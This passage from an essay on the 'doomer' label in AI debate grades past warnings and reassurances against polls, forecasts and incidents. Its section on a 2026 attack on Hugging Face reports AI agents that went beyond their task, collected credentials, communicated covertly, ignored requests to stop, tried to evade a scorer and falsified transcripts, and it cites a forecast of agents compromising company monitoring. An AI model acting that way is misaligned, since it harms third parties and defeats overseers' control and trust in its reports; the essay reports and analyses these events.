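Along with the small change in the Reuters/Ipsos figures, this suggests that the events of that autumn mostly made people think about AI more often, rather than persuading them that it was dangerous, which many already believed. The polls can't separate the effect of Coxon's warning from the effect of the attack on Hugging Face, which was in the news at the same time. A rise that happens within a week can also disappear within a few weeks, particularly if nothing else happens.

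Republicans and Democrats held unusually similar views about extinction, with 17 per cent on each side thinking it almost certain. They differed more on a pause, which 58 per cent of voters on the left and 44 per cent on the right favoured. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If the parties take opposite sides on a bill, this gap may well widen, and warnings that now reach both audiences would start to sound partisan to one of them.

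### Distress

A warning can do harm even when it works, if it leaves people anxious about something they can hardly influence. The clearest figures again come from climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it affected their daily lives, and 56 per cent agreed that humanity was doomed. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey, and agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, even when the statement is that humanity is doomed. But it is still worrying that so many people reported trouble in their daily lives.

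Anxious people don't necessarily give up. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues found in a 2022 study of 32 countries that people who were more anxious about the climate had poorer mental wellbeing in nearly all of them, but also did more for the environment in most. Anxiety may drive people to act, or campaigners may become anxious because they read more bad news, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which. The findings do suggest that a campaign can gain supporters while making them unhappy.

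It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. Americans under 30 worry more than those over 60 about the speed of AI, which matches the age pattern for climate change. A single case, like that of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, can't show how common serious distress is or what causes it. Fear of an AI catastrophe comes mostly from what people read and hear, because nobody has lived through one, whereas someone who has lived through a flood or a heatwave has reason to worry about the climate even if no campaigner ever speaks to him. If the danger from AI turns out to be imaginary, the people who gave the warnings will have caused that distress for nothing. The distress therefore belongs among the harms of a warning, and it is a good reason to tell frightened listeners how uncertain the danger is and what they can usefully do about it.

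## How warnings and reassurances about AI have fared so far

Some warnings and some reassurances about AI are now old enough to check. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date is right if it happens by then and wrong if it doesn't. A single occurrence is enough to refute a prediction that something won't happen. Either kind of prediction remains open until the event happens or the deadline, if there is one, passes.

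### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Dario Amodei and his then colleagues at OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. They admitted they were not sure that withholding it was the right decision.

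François Chollet, creator of a popular AI programming library, was among those who called the decision fearmongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

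OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Anyone has been able to use GPT-2 since then, and no wave of abuse followed. Because the company dropped its precaution, this case tests the warning more clearly than is possible for most warnings. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was early rather than wrong about language models in general, since criminals now use much better ones to write scam messages.

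In 2025 OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected that the company had sensibly released the model in stages and that many security experts had thanked it, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). He thought the new account implied that nobody should act on a concern without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Holding back a text generator for nine months did little harm, so the caution was defensible even though the feared misuse didn't follow.

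### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined and then left OpenAI, published a forecast in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right, with a few exceptions, including a predicted rise in AI propaganda that had not happened. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*.

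*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their coding and then their research during 2027, and reaching superintelligence by about the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone. Eli Lifland, another of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

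Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with its pace in the story, and estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the forecast of $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that one company would lead its American rivals by three to nine months, but the forecasters later judged the real gap to be two months at most. They had expected the most extreme outbursts from chatbots to stop, but conceded that Elon Musk's Grok, which called itself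 "MechaHitler" in July 2025, might be a counterexample.

If progress continued at 65 per cent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. One of them later wrote on Second Thoughts that revenue had pulled further ahead of the prediction. On the evidence so far, *AI 2027* was right about the direction of events and overestimated most of the speeds, but the dates for its central claims have not yet arrived.

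### Office jobs and biology

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). At 10 per cent, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, more than twice as many as when he spoke.

Nothing on the scale Amodei predicted has happened yet. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no material rise in American unemployment due to AI. But the national rate is a poor test of the claim about entry-level jobs, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Economists at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to that of other workers, and the gap has grown since. That is still far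 short of the half Amodei predicted, but his five-year forecast runs until May 2030.

In biology, the worry is that AI will let untrained people make dangerous viruses. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of part of this claim. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of tasks that stood in for making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

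Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts had expected 27 per cent and superforecasters 12 per cent. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps and probably did better at growing cells, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The experts were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but the trial can't show how much AI helps, because so few people finished. The experts had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the results, and their best estimate for the core tasks was 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the experts' figure. The models tested are also more than a year old. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would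 have to find.

### Sacks's "Doomer narratives"

In an August 2025 post, David Sacks wrote that no self-improving model had left its rivals behind, and that the best models were bunched together while companies kept overtaking one another (Fortune, reprinted by Today Headline). Both claims were true, and the graders of *AI 2027* also found the race closer than they had expected. But *AI 2027* predicted the rapid climb for 2027, so Sacks was declaring it wrong two years early. A close race also doesn't make AI safe, since companies that are nearly level have more reason to hurry.

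He welcomed open models because they stop any one company from gaining too much power, and he said they offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. A year later OpenAI warned that open models would soon match the abilities its own agents had used to break into other companies' computers. Both can be right, because a technology is harder to monopolise or control when many people own it.

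Sacks thought predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. Fortune contrasted his view with a survey showing that layoffs had jumped in July 2025 and that nearly half of them were connected to AI or other new technology. But no large rise in unemployment followed, so his claim has held up so far.

His boldest reassurance was that people had to supply context, prompt the models heavily and check their output. He wrote that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. Marc Andreessen had likewise written in June 2023 that people control AI and that it has no goals. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post by a critic of *AI 2027*, made the more testable prediction that "nothing particularly scary" would happen by the end of 2027.

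### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, most of them in isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and nearly all the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among them.

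AI agents that were not supposed to discuss anything with each other found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used, and also reached the internet through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained control of some of its servers. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

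Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack, and some wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task but continued. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked, although Fortune (2026) had first reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of those that Wijk and colleagues checked contained small-scale fakes. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade, so the effort gained them nothing.

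An OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and let the company remove confidential details. Their account is still the best independent evidence, and OpenAI's own account agrees with most of it. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations, and The Nation notes that Meta has disclosed a case too.

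#### Which warnings does it bear out?

The attack supports the old warning that a system trained to score well will look for ways to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's account gives the example of a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that kept collecting points instead of finishing the course. The July agents did the same thing on a much larger scale and attacked third parties in the process.

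OpenAI's findings partly support Nick Bostrom's argument that a capable machine will gather resources whatever its goal. OpenAI found agents collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, even when this did nothing for their own task. But Bostrom also expected such machines to resist being switched off. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes nearly the opposite, reporting that several agents cut their own runs short in experiments meant to help the others.

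The attack doesn't confirm predictions that AI will turn on humanity or improve itself beyond human control. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Once OpenAI noticed the activity, it stopped the runs, which ended it. The incident also has no bearing on predictions about jobs or biological weapons.

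The reassurances have fared worse than the warnings. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". The agents chose the steps, including a target nobody had given them, so "zero" is no longer a fair description. Andreessen can still reply that people had set the test and could switch it off, and Sacks can reply that the agents' final aim, a good score, came from OpenAI.

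### The claims side by side

| Who and when | Claim | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 (warning) | People could use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | Little sign of misuse of GPT-2, but criminals use later models | Refuted for GPT-2, borne out for its successors |
| Amodei, July 2023 (warning) | Within two or three years, AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks | No known attack, and no clear help for beginners in the trial | Open, though the dates have passed |
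| Experts and superforecasters, for the 2025 trial (forecast) | 27% of beginners would finish with AI and 12% without | 5.2% and 6.6% did | Refuted |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 (warning) | Measurable predictions for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Partly borne out |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 (warning) | Rapid climb to superintelligence during 2027 | Graders moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Open |
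| Amodei, May 2025 (warning) | AI could end half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | No material rise in unemployment | Open until May 2030 |
| Andreessen, June 2023 (reassurance) | People control AI, and it has no goals | Agents attacked a company unasked | Refuted on control, disputed on goals |
| Sacks, August 2025 (reassurance) | No self-improving model has left its rivals behind | Several companies are still close | Borne out so far |
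| Sacks, August 2025 (reassurance) | Models are "still at zero" at setting their own objectives | Agents chose their own targets | Refuted |
| Sacks, August 2025 (reassurance) | Predictions of mass job losses are overhyped | No material rise in unemployment | Borne out so far |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027*, 2025 (reassurance) | Nothing particularly scary by the end of 2027 | The attack on Hugging Face | Refuted, if the attack counts as scary |

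### How the choice of claims tilts the score

Adding up the verdicts would be a mistake, because the total depends on who chose the rows. Sacks's post takes up three rows, but someone could treat it as a single claim, that the doomers were wrong, and call it either refuted by the attack or premature. A critic of the warnings could add a row for each date when someone expected superintelligence and it didn't arrive. It is hard to say whether Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was a warning or a boast, but *2025 in AI predictions*, a scored list of many people's forecasts, marks it mostly false.

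How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends heavily on how its predictions are graded, even when everyone accepts the facts. Seven of its 15 measurable predictions concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, progress averaged 75 per cent of the predicted pace, with a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories instead, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58 and 66 per cent. On one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can handle, progress was 4 per cent faster than their model's central path but a third slower than in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

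Counting correct predictions before their deadlines also tends to make the people who gave warnings look more accurate than they are. If someone warns that something will happen by 2030 and it happens early, the warning is already proved right and any assurance that it wouldn't happen is proved wrong. If it hasn't happened yet, neither claim can be judged until the deadline passes.

#### Have forecasters been too fast or too slow?

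Larger groups of forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that, based on AI's strong results on recent tests, its median expert was probably underestimating progress by a lot. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who forecast the 2025 test scores had predicted scores that were too high. They may have been a more enthusiastic group, and those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores.

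In mid-2023, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in about 2026. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028. Part of the delay may come from the definition, which requires one system to do several things that few companies are trying to do, such as passing a particular kind of Turing test and playing a video game from the 1980s.

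People who worry about AI have also underestimated how fast it would advance. Cotra published a model in 2020 that estimated when AI might transform the economy. Alexander later found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that AI methods would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent, according to a passage that a reader quotes under LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. This error made her predicted dates too late.

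Experts in the biology trial expected too much of AI, while the Institute's experts expected too little. This difference is less surprising because the studies measured different things. The Institute compared its experts' forecasts with test scores, while Hong and colleagues watched beginners handle cells, so someone could forecast the scores perfectly and still be wrong about the harm.

### Why success on capabilities doesn't confirm extinction

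Evidence favours one view over another only if the two views predicted different things. Many people who expect AI to cure diseases and enrich everyone also expected it to write code and earn billions. When AI does these things, their track record improves as much as that of people who expect it to kill everyone.

Suppose that a woman puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent. She thinks that agents as capable as today's had a 90 per cent chance of appearing by now if AI is going to cause extinction, and a 75 per cent chance if it isn't. Once they have appeared, her estimate should rise to

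(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 per cent. If they had failed to appear, it should have fallen to about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why slow progress would count against the warnings more than fast progress counts for them. Extinction requires very capable AI, while very capable AI need not lead to extinction.

A model's misbehaviour is more informative than its abilities, because people disagree more about whether to expect it. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July, a reader of the *AI 2027* grading complained that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. Anyone who was confident that current training methods produce obedient agents should be less confident after the attack. How much less depends on whether the cause was careless testing, which a company can fix fairly quickly, or the way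 companies train their models.

Cotra takes the more worrying view, though she admits that she badly underestimated the attack before she investigated it. She expected a few agents that had escaped separately, but found hundreds working together. In August 2026 she wrote that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could plausibly then compromise the company's monitoring, recruit its newer models and eventually gain control of systems that governments depend on.

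By the end of February 2027, researchers should be able to use a simulation to test the first step, since her forecast is about what agents could do, not what they will have done. A simulation can't settle whether a company would fail to notice for long enough, or whether governments would hand over so much, because those steps depend mostly on people.

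## What the label does to debate and policy

Anyone can check Ajeya Cotra's forecast about hidden AI agents against tests and incident reports, but a listener who first hears someone call her a doomer may not bother. The label could also lump people who think extinction is possible together with people who think it is certain, shift discussion from the claim to the speaker's temperament or motives, and make speaking up harder.

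### Who ends up in the same camp

In November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, TechCrunch ran the headline "Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors". Decels are people who want AI development to slow down. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which cites the article, argues against sorting people into two opposing camps. Many people worry about both biased software and extinction, and want rules on each.

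The label can also affect survey evidence. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" point of view. He may be right about the questions, but if researchers who dislike that point of view refuse to answer, the survey will overstate how worried the field is.

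By the autumn of 2026, the label "doomer" covered people who openly disagreed with each other. The Dossier described two camps of doomers: effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area who want AI halted, and companies like Anthropic that build it. It accepted that most were sincere, but claimed they all agreed that they should be in charge.

There is some truth in this. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that Yudkowsky had once wanted his own team at MIRI to build a powerful AI and use it for one decisive act, which she called a coup. But she said it as an accusation, and both of them now campaign for nobody to build such a system. Elmore also complained that Yudkowsky's public behaviour made it harder for her to do AI safety work "in the public eye", as happens when outsiders see one camp and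 judge each member by what the others do.

Other writers group doomers with the people who sell AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that boosters and doomers are less different than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, September 2026) blamed the laboratories' "fixation on a coming machine god" for making an ordinary danger worse, after an OpenAI agent had breached a website of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. A reader of all these articles could reasonably take "doomer" to mean someone who wants AI banned, someone who makes it, or both.

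### From the claim to the speaker

Marc Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that professional AI safety experts were "paid to be doomers". The phrase casts doubt on the experts without addressing their arguments. In January 2026 Jensen Huang complained that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". His complaint is about the effects of the warnings, and it could be true even if the warnings are correct.

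A critic can use the label and still make claims that readers can check. When David Sacks attacked "Doomer narratives" in August 2025, he listed the predictions he thought had failed.

Calling someone a doomer discredits their judgements and their checkable claims equally. Their temperament is relevant when they ask people to trust their judgement, as Evan Hubinger did with his 10 per cent estimate. It is not relevant when they report something others can check, such as Anthropic's lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence.

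*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning and finds that they disagree mainly about what causes what and what will happen. One speaker attributed talk of existential risk to male status anxiety, and one compared it to a new religion. Six blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who worry about AI, like their critics, use psychology to explain their opponents' views.

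Hostility towards people seems concentrated among those who have already chosen a side. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used an AI model to label 64,776 posts from online forums devoted to supporting or opposing AI. The model classed 35.6 per cent of posts in pro-AI forums as toxic, and 29.1 per cent in anti-AI forums. Of the toxic posts in pro-AI forums, 63.5 per cent attacked people who oppose AI. General forums about AI were far more civil, and two-thirds of the toxic posts there attacked AI systems or companies instead of people. The study did not look at the word "doomer", and some of the forums are about AI-made pictures, so it shows only where insults are most common.

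### Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

A long quarrel in 2026 between two careful writers shows how arguments get mixed up with charges about character. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had doubted the danger for years. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage from March 2023 in which he said that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions. Anybody can test that claim by examining the assumptions. He also said that they shared a bad habit of thought, "not to mention membership", with the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which invites readers to judge the argument by the groups its believers belong to.

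On 20 September 2026 Alexander told Pinker on X that he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. He also accused Pinker of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any offence but maintained that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous and that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person.

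According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents seriously, and wanted careful engineering backed by independent oversight, legal liability and human control.

Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that anyone can extrapolate from mice to humans to a superintelligence, because every system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied in an open letter of his own that each generation of GPT had been better than the last at almost everything, and that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' test scores. He added that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "bigger" is a vague word. This is a strong reply to anyone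 who thinks AI can't surpass people in general ability, but it doesn't show that a system cleverer than people would harm them, which is the claim Pinker finds most absurd.

Alexander also called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's sentences back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each one. Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), uses those words as the heading of its first section. It appeared on 23 November and takes most of an hour to read.

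Four days later the critic Hollis Robbins (2026) pointed out in a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, that both men think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and don't want it banned. This is close to the truth. Alexander favours more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down, while Pinker favours oversight and liability. These policies differ considerably, but a government could adopt all of them. The two men disagree mostly about the probability of extinction, which Alexander has put at between a fifth and a third. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

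People can reasonably argue about whether Pinker treated his opponents fairly, but a reader would learn nothing about AI from the answer. Still, the insults had one good effect, since Pinker and Alexander might never have written out their arguments at such length if Alexander had not felt insulted.

### Does the word change anyone's mind?

No published experiment seems to have tested how the word "doomer" affects an audience. Researchers could easily test this. They could show people the same warning from the same expert, randomly describing the expert to each person as an "AI safety researcher" or an "AI doomer", and then ask how much they believed the warning and trusted the expert, and whether they would repeat the warning to a friend.

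The closest experiments concern the term "conspiracy theory", which many people also see as a way to dismiss a claim without answering it. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Michael Wood gave 150 people a list of historical and speculative theories. They rated the theories as equally likely whether they were called "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". Wood then gave 802 people a news article about an invented political scandal. Those who read about "conspiracy theories" believed the accusations about as much as those who read about "corruption allegations".

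Karen Douglas of the University of Kent and her colleagues later got the same result with other statements, such as the claim that small, unknown groups have more power than heads of state. The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing* reports that the choice of label made no difference to how believable or controversial people found the statements. According to PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory*, Douglas's team suspected that people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it.

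If "doomer" works like "conspiracy theory", listeners mostly learn what the person using the label thinks, and nobody changes their mind. But the comparison is imperfect. "Doomer" describes a person rather than a claim, and Wood did not ask whether people thought less of whoever put the theory forward. Many people also enjoy conspiracy theories, which may cancel out the stigma. And most people can form some view of a corruption story on their own, but on AI they depend heavily on whom they trust, so a label that lowered trust in the person giving the warning could do more to reduce belief in it.

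Critics of the research also point out that a label can stop people from discussing an idea without changing their beliefs. Anthony Lantian and colleagues found in 2018 that people who had written a text defending a conspiracy theory expected harsher judgement from others than did people who had written one against it. Their study provides evidence about embarrassment, which Wood's experiments could not detect.

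The two sides of the climate debate have called each other "alarmists" and "deniers" for decades. Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed such labels in 2015 and argued that they harden the two sides and distract from the reasons people hold their views. This is plausible, but the review did not measure how the debate would have gone without the labels. American politicians had also divided over the climate for other reasons, including who would pay for cleaner energy, so it is hard to tell how much the labels contributed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that discussion of AI's dangers would get worse if the subject became politicised in the same way. In September 2026 Republicans and Democrats still gave similar answers about extinction, so any such politicisation was still limited.

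### The price of speaking up

People who warn about AI now risk being accused of inciting violence or serving China, as well as being laughed at. After the firebomb attack on Altman's home in April 2026, the short seller Steven Balik told Shapira, in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, that Yudkowsky was an "esoterrorist" because he had written about airstrikes. Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI, said that people like him had been accused all week of calling for violence. The following month, the journalist Robert Wright accused the pro-AI lobby of smearing Bernie Sanders and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China. In October, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that attacks on anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists, had become the industry's main way to stop the alarm from spreading. He is on the side under attack, so he is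 hardly impartial.

Climate science offers the best evidence that fear of seeming dramatic can affect what experts say. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared past climate assessments with what later happened, and found that scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much, despite constant accusations of alarmism. In 2007, for example, the UN's climate panel gave a range for future sea level rise that left out any speeding up of ice flow into the sea, because nobody could model it well. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to the value scientists place on restraint and detachment, which makes a startling result feel unscientific even if it is correct.

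Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues went further in 2015, arguing that outside attacks had influenced the science itself. Their example was the "pause" in global warming after 1998, which opponents of climate policy had often cited. Scientists began to use the term in their own papers, although the period was too short to show that the trend had changed. Lewandowsky's team suggested that scientists were afraid of confirming the stereotype of the alarmist and overestimated how many people shared their critics' doubts. Other climate scientists replied that the slowdown was real and that they had studied it because it was interesting. Neither paper separated the effect of the word "alarmist" from that of other pressures on scientists.

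The same pressure probably exists in AI. Jacob Coxon complained that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and *ARCHES* recommends watching whether AI researchers feel able to say honestly, in private and in public, what they expect. This pressure doesn't establish that the true risk is higher than researchers admit. Brysse and colleagues could compare climate predictions with measured temperatures and sea levels, but nobody can check predictions of extinction that way. There is also pressure in the other direction. In an office where most people put the risk at 10 per cent, a newcomer who thinks it is one in a thousand may keep quiet for fear of seeming complacent. The climate research therefore supports asking AI researchers anonymously, but it doesn't justify adjusting their answers upwards.

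### The case for having a name

The people warning about AI catastrophe spend tens of millions of dollars a year to change the law, which makes them a political movement. Critics need a name for it, and the movement hasn't supplied one. Many of its members used to say "AI safety", but that term also covers engineers who make chatbots more reliable and want no new laws. Pinker, in his November essay, claims to be in favour of AI safety and against AI doom. Some of Yudkowsky's allies tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is accurate, but few people could use it seriously before a congressional committee.

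Some people labelled doomers have adopted the insult. Shapira's podcast is called *Doom Debates*. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, he invites listeners to board the "Doom Train" and explains his "Doomer DCF", a way of valuing shares if the world may end. Staff at some Berkeley organisations that work on AI risk also reportedly use "doomer" among themselves without malice. Militant campaigners for women's votes likewise adopted "suffragette", which the *Daily Mail* had coined in 1906 to belittle them.

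The NESS (2016), a blog on science and scepticism, argues that dismissive labels such as "pseudoscience" are fair when detailed arguments support them, and that they help people recognise a familiar pattern. By that standard, a critic may call Yudkowsky a doomer if they also explain why he is wrong to think extinction is nearly certain. The same explanation would not justify calling Lina Khan a doomer, because she put the chance at about 15 per cent.

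The defence therefore justifies having a name, but only partly justifies "doomer". A political movement's name should indicate what the movement wants, and "doomer" does not. It covers both PauseAI, which wants development to stop, and Dario Amodei, who rejected a pause.

#### Replacements and counter-labels

The most commonly suggested replacement, "AI pessimist", has the opposite fault: it is too broad. It also fits Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who are very pessimistic about what AI companies do but think talk of extinction is nonsense. Rob Bensinger's scale of risk is more exact, but its four names are hard to use in headlines.

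Any single-word label may become pejorative over time, because people who dislike a group come to dislike its new name too. Steven Pinker named this process the "euphemism treadmill" in the 1990s. Descriptions such as "people who want a ban on superintelligence" or "people who think extinction at least 10 per cent likely" are clumsy but less prone to this, because they include the view an opponent would have to refute. Their length may also help, by making it slightly easier to talk about the idea than about the people who hold it.

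People called doomers have their own insult for their critics, "denier". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy's paper *AI Risk Denialism*, which appeared in 2021, a year before the earliest clearly dated uses of "doomer" about AI. "Denier" suggests that someone refuses to accept an established fact. When The Nation used "AI risk deniers" in September 2026, it was partly describing critics who had dismissed the reports on the Hugging Face attack as marketing. The word is fair for them, because the attack is well documented. But extinction from AI is not an established fact, so doubting it is different from denying that the climate is warming.

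"Risk denier" has much the same effect as "doomer". It groups Yann LeCun, who thinks engineers can keep intelligent machines under control, with Bender, who doubts that the machines are intelligent. It also implies that their doubts are a symptom of denial. "Accelerationist" is different, because the effective accelerationists chose the name in 2022 and it describes a policy. It is unfair only when people apply it to anyone who doubts the danger, including those like Bender who want much stricter rules.

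### Doomsday in the 1970s

Environmental forecasters met similar treatment half a century earlier. In 1972 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, published *The Doomsday Syndrome*, an attack on Paul Ehrlich and others who predicted ecological disaster. The title diagnosed them before the reader reached any argument, but Maddox also gave reasons. He thought they habitually assumed the worst would happen and ignored how people had solved such problems before. He was right about the famines Ehrlich predicted.

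In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex published a critique of *The Limits to Growth*. They reran its computer model and found that the collapse was postponed if technology slightly increased usable resources and pollution control each year. The same research was published in Britain as *Thinking about the Future* and in America as *Models of Doom*. The American edition included a reply from the team it criticised, who could answer the Sussex group's calculations point by point but had no way to answer the word "doom".

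The mockery did not prevent laws on particular dangers. The US Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1974 and the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. No large country adopted the general limits on growth that Meadows and colleagues had called for, but these would have been so costly that they would probably have failed even without the mockery. AI may well follow the same course, with laws on audits and incident reports passing while a ban does not. It would be a mistake to attribute either result to the word "doomer".

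### What did the label achieve in autumn 2026?

Critics used "doomer" freely after Coxon's resignation, but public concern about AI still grew. The Nation cites a Pew poll in which 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state rules. Senators who might once have feared the label were drafting bills to prevent catastrophes.

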